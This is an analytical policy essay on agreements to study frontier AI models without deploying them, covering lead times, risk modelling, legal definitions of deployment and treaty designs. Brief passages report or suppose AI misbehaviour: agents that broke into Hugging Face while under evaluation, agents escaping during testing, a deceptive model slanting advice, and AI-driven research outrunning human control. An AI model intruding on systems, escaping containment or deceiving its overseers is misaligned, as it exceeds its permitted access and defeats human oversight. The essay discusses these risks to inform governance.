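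The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of test, as the latest comparison shows. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) discusses a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which revised its index in late October to include more private questions and more real software engineering and scientific work. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth on the new version, whereas a Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old one. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each score 62. Qi thinks the revision was reasonable because the new index tests whether models can work on their own for long periods, and I see no reason to prefer the old one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.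 A lead of seven to nine months seems a fair current estimate, though all these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

No American company is close to having that lead over its American rivals. If the 18 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro correspond to seven to nine months, the three points between Claude Fable 5.2 and its closest competitors correspond to a little over one month. This conversion is crude because scores do not rise steadily, but the lead would have to be many times larger to leave time for a serious program of study.

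Catch-up time is also shorter between companies with similar resources. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader and no help from diffusion would make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because compute has grown since the leader did the same work. So a leading company that stopped to study alone would probably have weeks, while the leading country might have a year. Hubinger's "largest AI coalition" would have to be something like all the American developers, and they would need a law or an agreement among themselves to act together.

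### What a one-sided pause achieves in Gan's model

Gan's model suggests that a leading country would gain little from a foreign rival's cooperation, at least for the first year. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, using a capable AI is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one with unknown properties. The knowledge gained from safety research permanently reduces both dangers, and a year of research at the normal rate cuts them to 36% of what they would have been.

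The leader can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. On these numbers, the leader can get almost all the benefit of a year's agreement by itself.

| | The first country to finish ends the danger from both | Both countries continue to the end |
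|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the second row, the leader spends the year serving customers with its existing models and devotes no compute to safety research, and the probability falls only to 71%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the research. But Gan assumes that the research works. If Segerie were right that looking inside models yields little, a year of interpretability research would produce a result closer to the second row than the third.

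The result depends heavily on an assumption Gan calls first-arrival closure, under which the first country to reach the end of the period also removes the danger from the other country's AI, for example by some defensive intervention. After its pause, the leader restarts with more compute and more safety knowledge, finishes first and makes both countries safe. Gan is clear that first-arrival closure is assumed and does not follow from the model. Without it, the follower continues to the end with its own weaker safety research, and the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%.

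This assumption is a particular problem for a study-only developer. It could not make a defensive intervention with a model it refused to deploy, unless people could do the job using only what they had learned from the model. Gan's numbers therefore support studying for a year and then deploying, which is also how Hubinger imagined the microscope period ending. They give little support for a country studying indefinitely while its rival finishes.

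How the follower uses the leader's findings makes a large difference. If both countries continue to the end but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, a one-sided pause brings the probability down to 47% instead of 94%. If the follower does its own safety research at the leader's normal rate, the probability is 62%. A leader that cannot stop its rival may therefore do more good by publishing safety findings than by winning, even though publishing can also speed up the rival.

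Another assumption helps explain why the one-sided and mutual pauses have such similar results. In the model, the leader pauses at the start of the 18 months, and the follower's AI is harmless until it reaches the level at which the leader paused, so the follower cannot cause a catastrophe during the 12 months. If today's AI models are already dangerous in careless hands, a one-sided pause would probably do less than Gan's 29% suggests.

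Gan puts three quarters of the danger in roughly the last three months of the period, so a year of safety research at the beginning can do a lot of good before most of the danger arrives. In a version where the period lasts 36 months, the best one-sided pause leaves a 49% probability of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race.

All of these are scenario values. The 18 months, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% risk from the leader's own AI at full speed come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents the results as an illustration. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but comparing the rows shows which assumptions a defender of one-sided study has to accept.

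An agreement offers more time. In the model, a one-sided pause cannot exceed 12 months without giving up the lead, whereas a mutual pause of 36 months lowers the probability to 2.3% if the first to finish ends the danger. Whether countries would keep to such a pause is a separate problem. The AI Futures Project expects American restraint alone to gain "at most a year or so", and an international agreement to gain years or even decades. A leading country may not need an agreement with its rivals if study can produce what people need within a year, but no lead in the table above is long enough if it takes five.

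### Anthropic's experience of holding back

Anthropic has held back more visibly than most developers, so its record gives some idea of how long a leading company will hold back in practice. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind, citing less careful competitors. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited this decision in November when it organized a statement, signed by more than 1,000 people, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

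In April, two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic nevertheless restricted a model on its own. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and instead gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. This falls between study and deployment, since those organizations used the model for practical work. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

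The restriction lasted about two months. gentic.news reports that Amodei predicted China would replicate Mythos's capabilities within 12 months, so Anthropic does not seem to have waited until Chinese rivals were about to catch up. But they were not far behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks probably favors its own model, but a third is still a lot for a rival to win within weeks of the general release.

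By the autumn, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must slow the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the second part of the essay, published in November, he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

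The same essay commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is a short, partial version of a study-only rule, because the company can still study the model and use it for other work. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). On the crude conversion above, six weeks about equals Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI and Google.

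Critics disagree about whether the plan slows AI development too little or too much. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe course is to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all.

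Gan's model partly supports the worry about rivals. One policy in the model requires AI research to use a model from some months earlier, which resembles a much longer version of Anthropic's wait. If the leading country adopts this policy alone, the risk from its own AI falls from 75% to 68%, but the global risk rises from 80% to 87%. The policy slows the leader most near the end of the period, when the danger is greatest and the follower can catch up. A 14-day wait is probably too short to do much good or much harm of this kind.

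Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the voluntary wait to cost the company much. Giving up the revenue from its models would cost more, and Anthropic has not proposed to do that for even 14 days.

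## What counts as deploying a model

By the end of July 2026, selected organizations had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April to secure their software. Yet when Anthropic published two cryptographic results that the model had found, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, described the model as "(still) unreleased". A company can benefit greatly from a model without releasing it, so an agreement not to deploy models needs a more exact term than "release". Defining deployment as any use other than study is a reasonable start, but the definition doesn't settle cases where a single run of a model is both study and work.

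### Definitions in existing laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer must publish a safety report when it deploys a new frontier model. Under a separate rule for internal use, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models and send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months.

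New York began with a broader definition. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to others, except for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law. The bill barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken the law just by using its own model.

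The New York State Legislature has since replaced that text. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition almost word for word and no longer bans unreasonably risky deployment. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the remaining duties, which include reviewing safety measures before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

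The European Union's AI Act has no single definition of deployment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as making a model or system available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, including a developer's "own use in the Union". The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface.

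Under the European Union's *Recital 97*, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones, so frontier models would not qualify.

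Even so, it isn't settled whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and concludes that the Act generally does cover such a model, unless the developer built it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

That exemption seems to suit a study-only lab. The European Union distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the product goes on the market or into service. The Act does not define either kind, so Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance per year. He tentatively counts training models for interpretability research as scientific.

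But the exemption does not distinguish between studying a model and using it to study something else. A model built only to design molecules for academic chemists might qualify, even though the chemists would be using it in their work. A model that a lab trained for study but planned to sell later probably would not qualify, because science would not be its sole purpose.

### Access for people outside the company

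Offering a model to the public through an app or a paid programming interface is deployment under all of these laws.

Releasing a model to selected organizations usually counts as deployment too. In California, giving one outside user access is enough, unless the access is for learning about the model. Mythos Preview therefore fits the definition, because its users wanted safer software. An evaluation group that tested the same model for dangerous abilities would fall under the exception.

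Suppose a bank tries out an unreleased model on its real accounts for a month and reports any faults to the developer. Under California's definition, whether this counts as deployment depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, which the developer can describe however it likes. It would be easier to ask what the bank does with the results. If it changes its lending because of the model's analysis, it has used the model, even if it also reports faults.

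Downloadable weights (the model's parameters) are a harder case for a study-only developer because they are so useful for study. Outside researchers who have the weights can examine every activation, which they can't do through an app. But anyone else can download and use the same file, and the developer can't take the copies back. New York's original phrase "foreseeably available" handles this case well. The developer's scientific motives make no difference, because it can foresee that people will use published weights for more than research. The developer could instead let vetted researchers examine the model on the developer's own computers.

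### Use inside the company

Pistillo defines internal deployment as a developer making a model or system available for use within its own organization. OpenAI made GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it. Internal uses range from helping staff with small tasks to running large parts of the company's work. Pistillo's examples include AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made its data centers, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

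If an agreement copied California's definition, its members could stop selling their models and use them all to build better ones. They would lose revenue but keep much of the speed advantage that makes rivals reluctant to hold back.

New York's original definition covers internal use, with an exception for "training or developing the frontier model." On a literal reading, a developer could have a model write the code and choose the data for its own further training without that counting as deployment. If the developer described each successor as an updated version of the same model, most of its AI research might fit the exception.

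Distillation causes a similar problem, because much of a large model's ability could reach customers without the large model counting as deployed. Suppose a developer keeps its best model to itself, trains a smaller one on that model's outputs and sells the smaller one. Under California's definition, the developer has not deployed the large model, because no outsider has access to it. The smaller model may fall outside the law altogether, since California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's original text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the replacement text does not.

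The bank, AlphaEvolve and the distilled model all suggest a definition based on outputs, meaning anything the model writes or does:

*A developer deploys a model when it lets anyone, including its own staff, use the model's outputs for a purpose other than learning about that model.*

Under this definition, a company that distills a model has deployed it by using it to train another model. Researchers can still train a small network to imitate part of a large model, in order to see how the large model works, without deploying the large model.

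### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that they fall into 372 families of results. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

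OpenAI had done this before on a smaller scale. In February it published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In August it announced ten new results from an internal version of its next major model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI released that model to the public as GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

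Anthropic's work on cryptography is similar. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the two results from July, an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Outsiders still had to work out what the results meant. A cryptographer wrote *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* because people had been asking, and judged the two results very different in quality.

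Publishing these results was not deployment under California's definition, because it gave no third party access to the model. The answer under New York's original definition is unclear. OpenAI's repository describes the 4,000 problems as part of an evaluation, which would be exempt, but a regulator could argue that OpenAI was using the model to do mathematics.

The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it applies to foreign developers and users of an AI system when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo's example is a company that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its staff in Europe. On the same reading, a mathematician in Paris who builds on one of OpenAI's proofs is using the system's output. This would at most bring OpenAI's system within the Act's scope, where the research exemption might still apply, and would not make publication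 a form of deployment.

The output-based definition covers both companies. Under this definition, OpenAI was studying the model when it gave it 4,000 problems to find out how good it was at mathematics, and deploying it when it published the proofs for mathematicians to build on. OpenAI also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which are closer to study because they mainly inform readers about the model. The 3,600 or so problems that led to no published result would also interest someone studying the model, but they are of little use to a mathematician looking for theorems.

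Some mathematicians already object to this kind of use. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel whose advice OpenAI drew on, had asked AI labs a week earlier to stop testing hard problems on private models. It warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", as Constantin reports. Giving everyone the model would address that complaint, and OpenAI says it is working on a release. A non-deployment agreement would rule out a release, so it could address the complaint only by stopping the labs from using the model for mathematics too.

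### What a strict microscope rule would have allowed

A strict microscope rule would forbid any use of outputs, even to evaluate the model. OpenAI could have fed the model mathematical texts and examined its activations, but it could not have asked it for a proof. If researchers had found that the model represented fluid flow in a way no mathematician had thought of, they could have published a description, and mathematicians could have tried to turn it into a proof themselves.

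This would probably not have produced 372 families of results by October. Even the chess study by Schut and colleagues, the nearest precedent, used AlphaZero's moves to teach its concepts, which a strict rule would forbid.

The rule would also have added little safety for the formal proofs. A deceptive model might slant its advice about a business decision, but it can't get Lean to accept an invalid proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The rule adds more safety where nobody can check an output so reliably, as with a large computer program or a drug design. It also adds more where the knowledge itself is dangerous, since a correct attack on an encryption system is more harmful than a mistaken one.

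A definition of deployment that covered only published outputs would miss the uses that give a lab the largest private advantage. For example, a lab could ask its model for a better training algorithm, tell nobody and use it to build its next model. The 722 manuscripts, by contrast, went to everyone, including OpenAI's rivals.

### Interpreting a model, and using AI to do it

Researchers usually have to run a model to interpret it. The output-based definition doesn't count this as deployment, because they want to learn about the model. A strict microscope rule would also require them to ignore its answers or, as in Segerie's version, stop the run partway through the layers.

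A model's activations can contain answers, as the logit lens shows. With much better tools, a researcher might give a model an unsolved problem and read the solution from its activations. The researcher would then be using the model as an oracle, so an answer decoded this way should count as an output.

Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease is different, because its researchers studied how a model made its diagnoses instead of asking the model for a new biomarker. But the boundary isn't sharp, since someone who examines a disease model probably hopes to learn about the disease.

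When AI agents built on one model act as interpreters of another, people use the agents' outputs to learn about the model under investigation. By the output-based definition, the developer has deployed the model behind the agents but not the one they investigate. A study-only lab could reduce this problem by using an older, weaker model as the interpreter, if it were good enough. Under California's definition, neither model is deployed as long as the work stays in-house. New York's original text would exempt the agents if their work counted as evaluating another frontier model.

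The definition as worded would also allow a model to investigate itself, since its outputs would serve only to teach people about that model. But the researchers would then be relying on the model's own account of what it contains, and much of the point of using a model as a microscope is to avoid that. The definition needs an addition: *a developer also deploys a model when it relies on the model to carry out the investigation, even an investigation of itself.* Asking a model about itself and checking the answers against its activations would still count as study.

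### Non-deployment and containment

Non-deployment limits what people do with a model's outputs, whereas containment limits what the model can affect, for example by keeping it off the internet. A government laboratory that ran a model on computers with no outside connection and used it to design drugs would be deploying the model, even though it was contained.

An agent can also do harm before anyone uses its outputs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation, which is not deployment under either state's law. A study-only developer therefore needs containment as well.

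The European rules that Pistillo discusses partly combine the two. In chemicals law, "controlled conditions" requires measures to limit people's exposure to the substance, so research has to be contained to count as scientific. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts testing before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

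### A scale from inspection to public release

The table below orders the uses roughly by how far they go beyond studying the model and shows which ones each definition counts as deployment. For the EU, "deployment" means placing on the market or putting into service.

| Use of the model | Strict microscope rule | Output-based definition | New York, original text | EU AI Act | California, and New York now |
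|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the weights without running the model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Running it to examine its activations | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grading its outputs to evaluate it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Using it as an agent to interpret another model | Yes | Yes | Not if this counts as evaluation | Unclear | No |
| Publishing its outputs for others to use | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
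| Training a smaller model on its outputs | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Using it for the developer's own coding and AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a gap for work on itself | Probably | No |
| Giving selected organizations access for their own work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offering it to the public as a service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

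The strict microscope rule allows only inspection, while the output-based definition also allows evaluation. New York's original text clearly applied once a developer used a model for its own work. New York now shares California's definition, which applies only once outsiders can use the model.

The table is not ordered by danger. A chatbot that millions of people use to draft letters is near the bottom, and a model that designs its successor inside a company is higher up. Pistillo reports the concern that AI systems doing AI research could cause explosive growth in capabilities and leave people unable to understand or control the result. If that concern is right, California's definition leaves out the most dangerous use in the table.

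## What the agreement would have to forbid and allow

A pure non-deployment agreement would let parties keep training stronger models, though a ban on deployment could also be combined with limits on training. Other proposals do almost the reverse, restricting training while people keep using AI.

### A pure non-deployment agreement

Under the output-based definition, parties could use a frontier model's outputs only to learn about that model. This would rule out public release, internal deployment and nearly all distillation. The agreement would allow training at any scale. It would also allow interpretability research, as long as people rather than frontier models did the interpreting.

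The agreement would forbid publishing a model's weights. It would allow a developer to send them to another party for study, but the recipient would then have a finished model that it could deploy later, so it would be safer to keep the weights on the developer's own computers.

The agreement would also need a rule for models already in use. Few governments would sign a treaty that immediately shut down every chatbot, so the agreement would probably exempt models released before a certain date. A developer could then keep training an exempt model and call each new version an update, unless the agreement also limited that training.

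### The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt. They work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define for the treaty as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, they set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

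- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.
- For models that predate the treaty, further training is illegal above 10²³ operations.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a "frontier" model under California's law. It is also slightly below what some developers used for near-frontier models in 2025.

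To enforce the limits, the treaty requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common AI chip) in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

These limits would soon become ineffective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

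The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. As a last resort, parties could use sabotage or military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

People could keep using existing models, both as customers and inside AI companies, but not for restricted research. The treaty has no general rule on transferring weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall weights already published. The treaty also doesn't mention distillation, which would presumably count as ordinary training and so need no permission below 10²² operations, however powerful the original model is.

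Interpretability is not on the list of restricted research, and researchers could go on studying the 50 to 100 models that were already above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. But interpretability research can produce findings that make training much more efficient, as the work on induction heads showed, and those findings would fall under the restrictions.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's creators think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

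Under Plan A, deployment continues. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, makes continued public access to frontier models a basic requirement, on the grounds that people learn much more from using a model than from reading evaluation results. This is a serious objection to a non-deployment agreement, which would leave the public dependent on reports from the few people allowed to study the models.

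The plan separates data centers that run approved models for users from those that train new ones. AI systems that do AI research count as an "extreme risk" and may run only in the training centers, under strict controls. Nearly all research becomes public, including code and algorithms, but model weights are kept secure and may move only from a training center to one that serves users. The plan has no specific rule against distillation, but anyone distilling a model on a large scale would have to do it in a training center, where others could see it.

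Anyone could buy computing time in the training centers and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. This would greatly help interpretability, since most researchers today can't examine the best models. But nobody could look at weights or activations directly, and *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that this applies to AI researchers too. They would have to submit an analysis program and wait for its results. The results would leave through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, with its capacity auctioned among users. At that speed, a thief with the whole channel would need 23 days to copy out a trillion-parameter model (at two bytes per parameter), and everything sent would also appear in a public record.

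The transparency plan very roughly estimates that if the research is published, 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed data centers. The plan accepts this on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects. An Alignment Forum comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that people might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would see what chips are doing, but not how they would decide what to prohibit.

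| | Pure non-deployment | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public release** | Forbidden | Existing models stay in use; new ones must respect the training limits | Allowed |
| **Internal deployment** | Forbidden | Allowed, but not for restricted research | Allowed; AI research only in training centers |
| **Weight transfer** | Only for study | No general rule | Only between secure data centers |
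| **Distillation** | Only for study | Same limits as other training | No specific rule, but visible |
| **Training stronger models** | Free | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations | Slowed, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 |
| **Interpretability research** | Free, if people do it | Free, unless it improves training methods | Open to all, without a direct view of weights |

### What each design does to the danger

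Gan's model has a formula for the danger at any moment, which helps to compare the designs:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*)

Here λ is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *F* is the capability of the best models, on a scale from 0 (AI that can automate machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger from use, which adds up month by month. The second term is the danger from training stronger models, which adds up with each gain in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

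A pure deployment ban reduces only the first term, the risk from use. In Gan's baseline, a leading developer that trains and deploys at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months, and the two terms contribute equally. This means it has a 50% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from use and a 50% chance of avoiding one from training, which multiply to a 25% chance of avoiding both. If a ban removed the risk from use entirely, a 50% chance of catastrophe would remain. In practice a ban would remove only part of the risk from use, because thieves can steal an undeployed model and an agent can escape during testing.

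The ban would also free a lot of computing power. At full speed, Gan's developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the other 45% for customers. Gan doesn't consider what would happen to that 45% under a deployment ban, but the model's equations and baseline values give these results if the danger from use falls to zero and the two terms are equal at every level of capability:

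| Use of the compute that served customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Capability research | 59% |
| Safety research, including study of the models | 16% |

In the second row, development takes less than 15 months instead of 18, so the developer reaches each level with less safety knowledge. The values behind the table are assumptions, especially the rate at which extra compute produces safety knowledge. But the comparison suggests that an agreement should specify what developers may do with the chips they no longer need for customers. Otherwise, AI companies could end up doing little besides training models.

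Scher and colleagues' treaty mostly removes the second term. The first remains because people keep using existing models, but it shrinks as safety research continues. By the same equations, the total danger from an indefinite freeze is only about 12 times the danger in its first month. The chance of catastrophe is 3% if developers stop at the bottom of Gan's scale and 46% if they stop halfway up, so a training cap is worth much more if it comes early.

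Plan A keeps both terms and relies on *S*. If each year of safety research cuts the danger to 36% of what it was the year before, as in Gan's model, the six years between the deal and the pause would cut it to about 0.2% of its original level. Few people would expect research to keep reducing the danger at that rate, but the calculation shows why Plan A's supporters want a long, slow approach to the most capable models.

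The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a policy that goes in the opposite direction from a deployment ban. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources out of that research, for example into inference and new applications. In Gan's terms, this policy accepts more danger from use in exchange for less from training.

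### The stockpile problem

Under a pure non-deployment agreement, each party would build up a stockpile of finished models that it could deploy at short notice. A party that wanted to break the agreement would already have the model and the chips used to study it, and would only have to give the model a different task. Breaking a training cap would take longer, because the party would first have to assemble enough chips and then train for weeks or months.

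The temptation to deploy the stockpiled models would grow over time. Suppose the parties sign in 2027 and train a new generation of models each year. In 2028, a party that broke the agreement could deploy a model one generation better than those the public was using, and by 2031, one four generations better. The other parties could respond by deploying their own stockpiles, and the world would have to adapt to four generations of progress in a few weeks. The same could happen if the agreement expired. Thieves would also have more to gain each year, and a country outside the agreement that stole a finished model would have no obligation to leave it unused.

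Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. It is much easier to tell whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden work.

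Parties could make their stockpiles harder to use. They might keep few chips outside the clusters needed for training, but those clusters can also run models. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centers. Such switches might also prevent a party from using its stockpile, but the parties would need to be very confident that nobody would use them for any other reason.

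### Whether to cap training as well

The main argument against a cap is that it would hold back study, which is the strategy's purpose. If many of the worst problems appear only in large models, as Anthropic suspects, researchers limited to today's models might learn to make those models safe but still know little about later ones.

But interpretability is far behind training. If Amodei's estimate is right, Anthropic has found only a small fraction of the features in a single model, so researchers could spend years studying the models that already exist. During that time, stronger models would add to the danger and the stockpile without much improving people's understanding.

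A cap also has drawbacks that a deployment ban avoids. It works only with restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues themselves call "normally a bad idea". Governments would have to decide which discoveries about neural networks were too useful to publish. Chip production could continue under the cap, so developers might advance very quickly once it was lifted. The treaty lets its council limit chip production partly for this reason.

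As a compromise, the agreement could raise the cap in steps. Parties could train one new generation, study it, and train the next only after an independent body had judged the findings. They would never hold more than one undeployed generation, and researchers would still see new kinds of behavior as they appeared. For a study-only strategy, this seems better than unrestricted training or a permanent cap, provided the independent body can resist pressure to approve the next step.

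### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice between limiting use and limiting development in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country could deploy fixed, land-based defenses at only two sites (later one), with up to 100 interceptors at each, though it could keep developing and testing them at agreed ranges. But each promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

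A ban on deployment alone gives little protection against a mobile system, because a country that has tested one can deploy it widely before its rival can respond. Trained models are even more mobile, because developers can copy them in hours.

The treaty did not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began with field tests of a prototype and did not cover laboratory work. Satellites could observe field tests but not work inside a laboratory. Work on AI models has no such visible stage, since developers study, test and use them on the same chips in the same buildings.

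In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program that included research on space-based lasers. Two years later his administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons, even in space. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, noted that the treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. He concluded that the ban on developing space-based systems covered only those devices. A statement attached to the treaty dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles", and Sofaer read it as restricting only their deployment.

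Smith and Senator Sam Nunn rejected this reading. They read the word "currently" as a sign that the definition would also cover later devices, and they thought the attached statement concerned only fixed, land-based systems. The administration insisted that it was right but said the program would follow the stricter reading in practice. The Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

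The dispute arose because the treaty described a technology as it stood in 1972, and the technology later changed. An agreement on "language models" would have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues try to avoid it with a very broad definition of AI and a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A non-deployment agreement would also be open to abuse because its central rule depends on why a model is used, and a developer could describe almost any profitable use as an evaluation. One remedy would be to require parties to get consent before any doubtful use, so that a government couldn't reinterpret the rule by itself and carry on while others objected.

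The ABM Treaty nevertheless lasted for 30 years while both countries continued their research, so a limit on deployment can last even if development is allowed. But the two countries gave up little by complying, because the defenses of the time worked poorly. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. Frontier AI models are already useful, so giving them up would be a much greater sacrifice.

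The treaty ended when deployment became more attractive. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. The United States had already tested ground-based interceptors in flight, as the treaty allowed, and it installed the first ones in Alaska in 2004. The permitted research had shortened the time from withdrawal to deployment to about two years, whereas a finished AI model could be deployed within days.

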